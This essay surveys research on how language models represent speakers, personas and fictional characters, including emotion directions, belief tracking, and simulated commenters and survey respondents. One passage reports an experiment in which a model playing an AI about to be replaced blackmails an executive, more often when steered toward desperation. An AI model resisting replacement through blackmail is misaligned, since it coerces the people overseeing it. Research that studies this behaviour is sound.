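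Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles. To find out whether the axis came from post-training, they added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models continued openings such as "My job is to". The speakers in these continuations were more often therapists and consultants, and fewer of them described a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", they used words like "friendly" and "kind" more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis already represented helpful human beings before post-training, which later added associations such as being an AI.

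When the base version of Gemma read the role-play that the post-trained version had written, its activations also had almost the same main dimensions. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because a ghost and an accountant use different words, so any model that reads their words will have different activations for each.

This kind of map represents types better than individuals. Each point averages up to 1,200 answers, which removes most of what would distinguish one consultant from another. The dimensions also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models give ordinary replies. Lu and colleagues expect most of the rest to concern content and grammar, and they doubt that a single straight direction fully captures even the Assistant.

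Another problem is that the roles came from assistants playing parts. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse features to compare a model's Assistant with the personas it role-plays and the characters in stories it writes. The role-play personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, but the story characters lacked it. The ghost on Lu and colleagues' map may therefore partly reflect an assistant playing a ghost, while story characters such as Ruth and Aldo may be represented rather differently.

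Marks and colleagues cite both the toxic persona and the Assistant Axis in support of their persona selection model, but they warn of a "streetlight effect", a bias towards finding whatever is easiest to see. Representations that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns afterwards. If so, researchers will mostly find the ones kept from pretraining, which support the theory.

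Something similar probably affects the search for individual people. A difference of means requires a property with a name and an opposite, such as evil and harmless, and dockside_dan's mixture of grievance, arithmetic and missing apostrophes has neither. Sparse features don't need to be named in advance, but someone has to recognise what they represent, and a type that appears in thousands of documents is much easier to recognise than a stranger who appears in one. Failing to find a feature for Dan is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent him. It might represent him as a combination of features for landlords, irritation and informal spelling, each of which it also uses for other people.

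### Whose emotion and whose belief

If a network builds people out of shared parts, it has to keep track of which parts belong to whom. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this for emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, then averaged its activations to get a direction for each emotion.

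These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the team raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and kept every other word the same, the "terrified" direction became more active.

The team then generated dialogues between a human and an AI, and gave each an emotion independently of the other's. This let them find separate directions for each participant's emotion while speaking and while listening. The direction for the human's anger while the human was speaking was very similar to the one for the AI's anger while the AI was speaking. The two directions for the listener's anger were also similar to each other. But the directions for the speaker's anger and the listener's anger were nearly perpendicular.

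The network thus has two slots, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other speaker's. The slots don't belong to particular characters, since the team found almost the same directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and again when they presented the dialogue as a story. In the rent-control thread, Dan's irritation would be in the current speaker's slot during his comment and move to the other slot when Okafor replies.

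The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the network can represent both emotions at the same token without mixing them. A predictor with one average voice for the whole thread couldn't do this. Of these findings, the slots come closest to showing that a model keeps two personas separate within one text. But the dialogues had only two speakers, so they don't show what happens when a third commenter joins.

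A model seems to have a representation of the present speaker ready before that speaker has said anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activations at the colon after "Assistant", where the reply is about to begin, predicted the emotions in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. The comparison used only eight prompts. The colon comes at the same kind of point as dockside_dan's name above his blank comment, where a model needs to switch from predicting Okafor to predicting Dan.

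A slot that can hold any person isn't a persona by itself, because the network still has to fill it with information from the earlier text. Researchers observed part of this process using passages in which two people feel different emotions and are each mentioned again later. Each time a person was mentioned again, the representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low.

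Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation of a character's emotion that stays active throughout a text, whether or not it affects the next words. A probe trained to find one picked the right emotion out of 15 between 71% and 83% of the time in four kinds of dialogue, and 39% of the time in a fifth. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But on natural documents the probe responded most to passages with hardly any emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The researchers suggest that if the model does keep a lasting emotional state for each character, it may store this information at earlier tokens and look it up when needed.

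Steering with the emotion directions changes what a character does. In one test, the model played an AI system that was about to be replaced and had discovered a compromising secret about the executive in charge. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. The test used an early version of the post-trained model playing an AI, and it used the directions from the stories, which resemble those for the present speaker. The result therefore doesn't show that the network can change one person's emotion without changing the other's. The emotion directions probably come from training on prediction, since they responded to the same prompts in broadly similar ways in the base model.

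Beliefs are harder to track than emotions because characters can be wrong. In the kitchen scene, Aldo knows that he has cancelled the surveyor and Ruth doesn't. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how three post-trained models handle a much simpler case. In their stories, one character fills a container with, say, beer, and a second character fills another with coffee. If neither can see the other, the second character knows about the coffee but not the beer. The model has to say what a character believes is in a container, or answer "unknown".

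They found that the network labels each character, container and drink according to whether it came first or second. It stores the labels of a character and a container with the drink that belongs to them. When asked about a character and a container, the network uses their labels to find the right drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the drink.

Copying activations between stories gave strong evidence that the network holds a pointer to the answer before it retrieves the answer itself. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer to the question is coffee. In another story, the characters appear in the opposite order with different drinks, and the answer is tea, which that story mentions first. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token before the answer from this other story into the original. In Llama-3-70B, which has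 80 layers, copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea, as expected if the network had already retrieved the drink. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activations must have contained a pointer to whichever drink the story mentioned first.

In other stories, a sentence states whether one character can see the other. The researchers left the story's text unchanged but replaced the activations on a sentence saying that a character couldn't see the other with those from a sentence saying that they could. The network's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, because the swap gave one character access to what the other knew.

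Like the emotion slots, these labels are reusable, so "first character" can refer to anyone, just as "present speaker" can. The network seems to use them to tell people apart, and to look up the details in the text as needed. If so, it may have no single representation of Ruth, only a way of retrieving what the story has established about her.

Most of the stories Prakash and colleagues used followed a rigid template and stated who could see whom, although the mechanism also appeared on a more varied set. In the kitchen scene, a model has to infer that Ruth didn't hear the telephone call. The team also tested answers to direct questions, but a model that can say what Ruth believes won't necessarily use that belief when it writes Aldo's reply. Researchers could test this by changing the network's internal representation so that Ruth knows about the call, then checking whether Aldo still answers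 "Four."

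## Generated comments and opinions compared with real ones

If a model has correctly inferred what dockside_dan is like, a comment it writes under his name should resemble the one he posts next. Researchers can test this by hiding a real comment, having the model write one in its place and comparing the two. The same method works for opinion polls, where the hidden text is a respondent's answer. Because Dan might have posted any of several comments, one mismatch is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. Most researchers therefore compare large sets of real and generated text.

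### The next comment in a Reddit thread

Kang and colleagues regard a base model as a mixture of possible speakers and call such models Persona Mixture Models. To test whether these models match real conversation better than post-trained models do, the team compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models on five collections of conversations. One collection consists of Reddit threads, and two consist of chats between people and AI assistants. In the fourth, pairs of people make bookings in Cambridge, and in the fifth, pairs plan a day's itinerary.

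For Reddit, they chose 1,024 points in two-person exchanges where one person was about to reply to the other, and had each model write eight versions of the reply. A base model's prompt ended with the username of the person about to reply, just as the rent-control thread ends with dockside_dan's.

In one thread, a video game player asks why people hate those who choose a certain character. The player writes without capitals or apostrophes and admits to dying a lot "because i suck". The base version of Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion weights, continued the thread as the player, writing "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better". The generated comment kept the player's spelling and modesty, but the real comment was about which characters the player switches to when frustrated.

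Perplexity, which rises with log loss, measures how well a model predicts the real replies. Kang and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on its own replies. If a model's replies are distributed like real ones, the two perplexities should be about equal.

The MAUVE score compares all the real replies with all the generated ones. Another model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and an algorithm sorts similar replies into clusters. This gives two histograms, P for the real replies and Q for the generated ones. The method then forms blends of the two,

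R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

and measures how far P and Q each are from every blend. P is far from the blends if people write kinds of reply that the model neglects, and Q is far from them if the model writes kinds of reply that people rarely do. Plotting the two distances against each other, rescaled so that a distance of zero counts as 1, gives a curve. The area under the curve is the score. It is 1 when the histograms are identical and close to 0 when they hardly overlap.

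The Vendi score estimates how many different replies a model gave among its eight attempts at the same comment. Eight paraphrases would score close to 1 and eight unrelated replies close to 8. The table shows the Reddit results for the three largest models.

| Model | Perplexity on real replies | Perplexity on its own replies | MAUVE | Vendi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
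| Mistral-Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

Post-training made all three models worse at predicting real comments and made the comments they generated more alike. For Qwen2.5, the loss on real comments rose from 3.7 to 5.0 bits per token, while the loss on its own comments was only 1.5.

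Kang and colleagues describe base models' perplexities on generated and real comments as nearly equal, but all three base models predicted their own comments less well than real ones, by 0.4 to 0.7 bits per token. The models seem to give too much probability to unlikely words, which then appear in the text they generate. Some of the real comments may also have been in the training data, which would have made those comments easier to predict.

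The base models' MAUVE scores look almost perfect, but they don't depend on which thread each reply belongs to, so moving a model's replies to the wrong threads wouldn't change its score. Perplexity does depend on the thread, but it combines the effects of all the information there, including the subject, the latest comment and who the writer is. To measure the writer's contribution, researchers would need to replace the writer's earlier comments with another person's and see how much the perplexity rises.

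The base models in the table also scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the chats with AI assistants. They scored much lower on the two collections in which people work on a task together, with 0.67 to 0.71 on the bookings and 0.56 to 0.64 on the itineraries. The post-trained Qwen2.5 even scored higher than its base version on the bookings, 0.75 against 0.71.

### Informing, requesting and thanking

A simulated speaker should also do what people tend to do at the same point in a conversation. For the bookings, Kang and colleagues had a program label each turn by its function, such as informing, requesting or thanking. They then compared how often each sequence of three labels occurred with real and simulated customers, using a measure that is 0 when the patterns are identical and grows as they diverge. The results favour base models only weakly. Qwen3's base version scored 0.33 and its post-trained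 version 0.39, but the difference was smaller for Mistral-Small, at 0.33 against 0.35, and Qwen2.5's post-trained version was very slightly closer to people than its base version. The labelling program also agreed exactly with human annotators on only 88.6% of real turns, so some of the measured divergence is labelling error.

The difference is clearer in the itineraries. Each simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. In one conversation, the other person first asked how the traveller was. The real traveller and the base model both replied that they were well, with thanks, whereas the post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions. Post-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The gap is somewhat inflated because post-trained models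 copied the list's wording, which made their wishes easier for the annotating model to detect. Still, post-trained models seem to have treated the list as instructions, while people mention what they want when it becomes relevant.

### A base model that writes and a post-trained model that chooses

Base models sometimes drift into a different kind of document, and over a long conversation they can lose track of the speaker's goal. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes base models that interrupted someone's life story with web code or a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. Other models had a narrator grow up in California and later claim to have always lived in another state.

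Base models also make typical human mistakes less often than people do, according to Kang, Wright and colleagues. A simulation of the commenter dockside_dan might therefore be right about a point of tenancy law that the real Dan has always misunderstood.

To counter the drifting, the team uses a tandem method. The base model proposes several replies, and a post-trained model picks one, which it must copy exactly. In one version, the post-trained model first writes down what the speaker believes, wants and intends to do next. In another, it checks the replies against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes. Because the post-trained model can't rewrite the replies, its own style shouldn't get into the text.

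The team says the tandem method gave the best accuracy and diversity overall, but its results were uneven. When Mistral-Small's base version proposed replies and the post-trained Qwen3 chose among them, the sequences of informing, requesting and thanking were closer to people's than any single model's were, at 0.28. The MAUVE score on bookings rose from 0.67 to 0.87, but on Reddit it fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93, and the replies became less varied. When Qwen3's base version proposed the replies, the score on bookings dropped from 0.71 to 0.40. Choosing can evidently worsen the results from a good set of candidates, and it can't add variety that the candidates lack. When the post-trained Qwen3 both proposed and chose, the scores were 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on bookings.

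### Whether readers and classifiers can spot the difference

People are poor at recognising generated comments. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) reports that simulated Reddit comments on the 2016 US election were hard or impossible to tell from real ones by eye. In a more formal test, described in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw a real Reddit conversation beside a generated one of the same length and structure.

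Kang and colleagues point out that a model can fool people without matching them. They discuss an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have done so 50% of the time, so these judges had noticed a difference but misidentified which one was human. A model can win such a contest by always giving the most typically human answer, whereas real people often give less typical ones.

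Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used a trained classifier instead of human judges. They had nine models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum, in the style of particular users. Each prompt included a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from their earlier replies. The classifier distinguished real replies from generated ones with at least 85% accuracy for every model on every site, where guessing would give 50%. Replies from base models were the hardest to detect. A model with 70 billion weights was no more convincing than models with about 8 billion.

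Describing the user in the prompt made almost no difference to how human the replies looked. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. We would expect this if base models infer a writer from text in the writer's own voice, as they do in training. But ten real replies also show what replies on that site look like in general, and no prompt contained ten replies by somebody else, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

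Replies that sounded more human were less like what the user had written. For Reddit, the typical similarity in meaning to the real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 is identical. Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 candidate replies, then chose the one closest in meaning to the real reply and the one that looked most human. These were the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

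The two tests differ in several ways, which may explain how the classifier could succeed despite the near-perfect MAUVE scores. Pagan and colleagues gave base models a description and a request, which is an unnatural prompt for them, while Kang and colleagues let them continue the thread. A classifier can also use any difference between real and generated replies, and toxicity was one of the best clues on all three sites, whereas MAUVE counts broad clusters of similar content. Kang and colleagues warn against using numerical summaries of meaning to tell people from simulations, because such summaries tend to leave out emotion and attitude. Their MAUVE scores are based on summaries of this kind, so the replies could differ from real ones in tone without lowering the scores much.

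### Resembling oneself more than the other speaker

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether a model follows the habits of the speaker whose part it takes. They used two-person conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written for English learners. Sixteen base and post-trained models read the first five turns and wrote the sixth, taking the part of the speaker who had the second and fourth turns.

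The real sixth turns resembled the same speaker's earlier turns more than the partner's, in features such as length and the use of function words. The models' turns mostly showed the same pattern, so the models had adapted to the part they were playing and not just to the conversation as a whole. Part of this pattern may come from the speakers' roles rather than their individual styles. A radio host asks short questions and a guest gives long answers, and a model that had learned this would show the pattern even if it had learned nothing about the individual guest.

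The models also copied the partner too much, the error that would put Okafor's semicolons into Dan's reply. In 62.5% of combinations of model and collection, the models' turns were closer in length to the partner's last turn than the real ones were, and in 79% they reused more of its words. Base models generally copied more than post-trained ones, although post-trained models repeated names more. Some of the apparent copying occurs because base models use few quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", so they automatically match a partner who has used none. Even so, copying is a rare case in which post-training brought models closer to human behaviour.

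### Working out what the person thinks before writing

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate real users' responses word for word. The models picked up the users' tone but often expressed the opposite opinion.

Their alternative is to train a model to first work out six aspects of the user's state of mind: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. In training, the model reads a post and a profile of the user, then writes a short description of one aspect, such as "empathy towards victims". A second model scores how well each of several such descriptions fits the user's real response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. The first model also learns to write whole responses after reasoning about the user's state of mind.

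The team tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, political blogs, emails, chats with AI assistants and Reddit threads about personal dilemmas. A judging model scored how far each generated response expressed the same points as the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100. The best competing model, which was trained by generating whole responses without learning to describe states of mind, averaged 10.4. The original model averaged 9.5, and training it to imitate real responses word for word lowered this to 6.5.

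In another test, 111 people wrote their own response to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it. HumanLM's version was the most similar to their own in 41% of cases, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two models.

These results support Andreas's idea that inferring a person's beliefs and desires is a useful step in predicting their words. They don't show that predicting text teaches a model to take that step, because HumanLM started from a post-trained model and learned the step from rewards. The low scores for imitation don't show that prediction fails to teach it either, because the scoring penalises a model whose comments reflect its uncertainty. Suppose a model correctly gives a commenter a 60% chance of supporting the rent cap. If it writes a supportive comment 60% of the time, as a good simulator should, it will agree with the real comment 52% of the time. A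 model that always writes a supportive comment will agree 60% of the time, although it less accurately represents what the commenter might say.

Simulated commenters could be useful even if they are often wrong. In *Virtual Comments*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes that LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, should show authors simulated comments from well-known members such as Eliezer Yudkowsky on their drafts. If a language model can predict an objection, the author may as well deal with it before publishing.

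Gwern also describes a problem with asking a model for highly rated comments. Such comments often report first-hand experience, so a simulated Gwern may claim to have tried the author's idea over 100 times without it ever working. The real Gwern might well make that kind of argument, but the model has no information about whether he ever tried the idea. A simulated dockside_dan would just as readily quote a repair bill with no evidence that it existed.

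### Life stories for simulated survey respondents

Opinion polls avoid the problem of judging whether two comments make the same point, because everyone chooses from the same answers. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) proposed using language models to simulate samples of human respondents. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) used three kinds of prompt to tell models whom to simulate: a list of questions and answers about traits such as age, income and party, a short first-person biography, or a description beginning "You are". Later researchers have used all three as standard comparisons. They also cite the paper as evidence that models represent the opinions of younger and more liberal people better than other people's.

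In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) replaced the list of facts with a life story. They prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 answers. One narrator in their sixties remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent the family's last money on roses at 29 cents a stem. Such a story conveys age, class, a voice and a way of looking at the past.

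The team then asked each narrator demographic questions, matched narrators to the real respondents in three Pew Research Center surveys, and had the model answer six to eight questions from each survey. They compared the two sets of answers by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to match the other. The table gives the average distances for the base version of Llama 3 70B.

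| How the prompt described the respondent | Medicine and food survey | Politics survey | AI survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Two random halves of the real respondents | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Life stories did best on all three surveys, but they closed only 4% to 14% of the gap between the better of the two short descriptions and the last row, which shows how close the simulation could reasonably come. With a second model, Mixtral 8x22B, a short biography did better than these life stories on two of the three surveys. The 18% improvement in the paper's abstract seems to come from comparing careful with random matching of stories to respondents.

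### Too little variety and too much

A model may also answer as other people imagine a Republican would, rather than as Republicans do. Kang, Moon and colleagues report that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models given explicit demographic labels tended to reflect how outsiders talk about a group. They also cite the same paper on flattening, in which a model loses the differences between members of a group.

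To look for both problems, the researchers asked simulated Democrats and Republicans about each other. They collected about 41,000 longer life stories, which base models wrote in the form of interviews while a post-trained model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or strayed off the subject. One survey asked how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded each party's supporters were. Real Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points higher than real Republicans did. When Mistral-Small had only a list of questions and answers about each respondent, the gap was 0.05 points. With the interviews, the gap was 1.02 points for Mistral-Small and 1.26 for Mixtral.

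GPT-4o, a post-trained model, produced a gap of 1.26 points, almost the same as Mixtral's, when it reasoned about each respondent before answering. But GPT-4o's partisans agreed with one another far too much, and Mixtral's somewhat too little. The standard deviation was about 0.74 points for real people, 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Mixtral. We calculated these figures from the gaps, which the paper reports both in points and in standard deviations. Mixtral's excess variation fits the Reddit results, where base models wrote comments that were less predictable than real ones.

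Simulated people with life stories can also reproduce some behaviour. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player divides money between themselves and a stranger whose party they know. In a 2015 study, real Republicans gave other Republicans 0.65 more than they gave Democrats. Mistral-Small's simulated Republicans treated both alike until the researchers told the model which year it was and filtered out inconsistent answers, after which the difference was 0.58. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the 2015 study, which would make its result easier to reproduce.

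### Matching a population and matching a person

Many published failures of simulated people come from post-trained models, so they are weak evidence against the idea that prediction teaches a model about writers. Kang, Wright and colleagues found much more variety in the same models before post-training, and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) states a similar conclusion in its title. Base models produce responses that vary too much and tend to copy the other speaker, and these failures are better evidence of the limits of what prediction teaches.

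Demographic labels can't single out a person, however well a model has learned to use them. Suppose a prompt gives someone's sex, party, race, age group, education level and income bracket. If these labels allow 3,000 combinations, each one describes an average of about 87,000 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. Singling out one adult takes 28 bits of information, and the labels provide fewer than 12, so the model has to guess the rest. If a simulated landlord mentions a bad knee in one answer, that answer has to stay in the context for later questions, because nothing else records which of the 87,000 people the model is simulating.

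A simulation can also match a population's overall opinions without predicting what each person thinks. If half the people in a town support a rent cap, a model that flips a coin for each of them will roughly reproduce the town's split but be wrong about half of the individuals. Wasserstein distance and MAUVE wouldn't detect these errors because they compare distributions.

The surveys with life stories couldn't have detected it either, because the narrators are invented and share only demographic traits with the real respondents. To test whether a model can predict an individual, researchers need that person's own words, which Wu and colleagues had. They also need to know how much worse the model does when given the words of someone else of the same age, income and party.

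## Fictional characters and named essayists

Forum comments and survey answers give a model little evidence about the person behind them. Stories and essays give it much more, and their writers chose the voices deliberately. A model has to follow a narrator and several characters who know and want different things in a story, or one person's views and manner in an essay, perhaps for thousands of words.

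### Linda, David and a lukewarm reference

Marks and colleagues quote a four-sentence story from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which several words depend on what a character knows, wants or hides. Linda asks David to recommend her for a vice-president's job because she doesn't know that he wants it too. The narrator says he has been pursuing it "quietly", so he is hiding his interest. The word "dilemma" fits only if David cares about Linda as well as the job.

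The most telling word is "lukewarm". A warm reference would help David's rival, and a refusal might make Linda wonder why. A lukewarm reference hurts the rival's chances without exposing David. A predictor based only on how former colleagues usually write references would have predicted praise.

However, the narrator explains almost everything, including what Linda doesn't know, David's two options and which one he chose. A model then only has to infer how someone might protect his own ambitions while writing a reference. The kitchen scene with Ruth and Aldo is harder because it leaves Aldo's wish to keep the house unstated. Marks and colleagues write that the model must also represent the beliefs and aims of the story's "implicit author". In the story about Linda and David, that author likes to spell out motives and consequences, which makes the closing remark about Linda's slim chances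 easier to predict.

Andreas gave similar examples in 2022, when language models were much weaker. In one, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, text-davinci-002 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the text said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then explained why this was wrong. Since the same continuation contained the correct physics, the mistake was Pat's and not the model's. These two versions are better evidence than the story about Linda because they differ only in how they describe Pat.

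In the other example, Syd forgets to pack lunch, eats Lou's from the office freezer, and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The plan fits Syd's aim of hiding the theft, but it is a poor one because Lou would probably notice that the lunch had been replaced with a bag of crisps, and Syd could have bought the crisps instead of taking Lou's lunch.

Single examples like these illustrate an ability but don't measure it. Andreas chose these two, and the same model also wrote the contradictory passage about grilled cheese. To measure how often a model keeps track of its characters, researchers need many scenes, a fixed rule for scoring them and an estimate of how often a model would succeed by chance.

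### What a character could not have overheard

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which the model can read a fact that its character has no way of knowing. In one, the character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. Each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact. Zhang counted how often replies contained the fact from their own scene, then subtracted how often they contained the twin's fact to cancel out lucky guesses.

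The main experiments used 11 models with downloadable weights, none with more than 40 billion parameters. Their characters revealed what was said in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would predict, and speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. In another set of scenes, the figure was 72 points for other people's private messages and 61 for actions the character couldn't see. When four of the models chose where a character would search, changing the hidden location also shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

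Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could hear and understand, but they mostly didn't apply those answers when writing the dialogue. Sometimes a character acknowledged the limit and broke it in the same reply, for example by saying that they couldn't understand a word and then mentioning the parking lot.

Commercial models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main conditions. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 36 points in one of them. In another condition, its rate fell from 26 points to 3 when it reasoned longer before replying. Good results could also depend on trivial details. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed.

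These models were post-trained, and they received the scenes as structured data with a character sheet, a format very unlike a novel's. A base model continuing ordinary prose might do better or worse.

Similar mistakes occur in longer stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a project on contradictions in generated fiction, has a category for characters who know things they couldn't have found out, and it also counts medieval characters with modern ideas. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives examples from interactive versions of famous films. In *Halloween*, Laurie calls out to Michael by name before she could know about him. In *Toy Story*, the narration mentions that there is no sign of Buzz Lightyear before any of the toys has heard of him. The models had probably learned the plots of these films in training, so they had to keep that information out of the story as well as whatever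 the prompt revealed.

### Whether generated characters sound different

Two characters can stay within what they know and still sound alike. Human authors are the natural standard for how different characters should sound, and they don't give their characters completely distinct voices. In *From stage to page*, Šeļa, Nagy and colleagues (2023) studied 3,301 characters from 2,324 plays that were either by Shakespeare or in French, German or Russian. They cite earlier findings that characters' styles differ detectably but stay within the range of their author's style. In their own data, minor characters tended to be more distinctive than major ones.

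A measure of distinctness has to include each character's consistency as well as the differences between characters, since characters who spoke at random would also differ from one another. *CML-Bench* (2025) combines the two in a score for generated film scripts. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) treats distinctness as an authorship problem, testing whether models can tell characters in 28 English novels apart by their quoted speech. The largest comparisons of human and generated fiction instead measure the choices an author makes about characters and plot.

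For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected 10,272 published short stories and had a model write a prompt that could have led to each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote their own stories from the prompts. The full collection has 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each story, such as how the author conveys emotion or whether the timeline jumps. Its answers agreed well with those of two human annotators on a small sample.

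The table shows some of the answers that bear on narrators and characters.

| Feature of the story | Human authors | Average of five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion appears mainly through explicit labels | 29% | 8% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |

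A classifier that used 257 of the answers, excluding those about prose style, separated human from generated stories with an F1 score of 93.2%, averaged over the two classes. Using only the answers about characters, it still scored 80.2%. It could also partly distinguish the models from one another. Claude's stories had the most uniform narrative voice, and GPT's often used gossip to advance the plot. Editing clichés out of the prose of 278 Gemini stories barely affected detection, so these habits involve more than wording.

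The models therefore have recognisable habits as storytellers, whichever characters they write about, but this doesn't show that the characters within a story sound alike. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) makes the related point that StoryScope's questions about perspective don't fully capture who is telling a story or whose point of view limits what the reader learns. The comparison of variety is also a little unfair. Human stories were about 22% more spread out than a typical model's, but they came from many authors, and one person who wrote 10,000 stories might be just as repetitive as Claude.

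Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, compared the protagonists of 200 human stories from a Reddit forum with those of 4,400 stories by eight models, using eight pairs of opposites such as complex and simple. Generated protagonists were more often stylised and more often changed during the story. Most generated stories also resolved the protagonist's situation, while most human ones left something open. Larger and smaller models wrote similar kinds of protagonist. The labels are fairly rough, since even the human experts agreed only moderately on them. The study also covered only protagonists, so it can't show whether they sound different from the other characters.

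Both studies gave instructions to assistants, so the tidy endings and stated morals may come from post-training. Base models haven't had a comparable test.

### What novels add to the training text

Developers have included novels in training data since the first GPT model. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested what novels contribute by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained each version on 2 billion words. One version's text came only from Wikipedia, and a quarter of the other's came from novels.

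The version trained with novels correctly guessed 63% of the hidden words in Wikipedia articles that neither version had seen, compared with 65% for the other version. It was worse at some first names but better at a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want" and "could". Predicting a pronoun often requires keeping track of someone the text introduced earlier, and training on novels evidently helped with this, even in encyclopedia articles.

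On unseen novels, the model trained on novels guessed 66% of the hidden words, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia version, and its loss was 1.03 bits per word lower. Much of this improvement must come from vocabulary and the conventions of dialogue. Roland and So also looked at the passages where training on novels had helped most, one from each of 50 authors, and found at least two characters in every passage. One from a romance reads, "He clenched his jaw tight, a telltale sign he wanted to argue." The sentence pairs a visible sign with the intention behind it, as seen by the woman he is talking to. Novels do this constantly, while people on a forum can only guess at each other's private thoughts, so fiction may be an unusually good source of evidence about how behaviour relates to states of mind.

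The experiment doesn't show that only fiction can teach this. Wikipedia has almost no conversation, so forum threads or private letters might have improved predictions of the same words. A stricter test would replace the novels with an equal amount of other text about people talking to each other.

### The character or the author

Unlike Dockside_dan, who wrote his own comment, Aldo speaks lines written by a storyteller. It is therefore unclear whether a model that writes Aldo's answer is simulating Aldo or an author inventing him.

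Let a be the author's habits and k the traits, aims and knowledge of the character who is speaking. Both are hidden variables, so the mixture formula becomes

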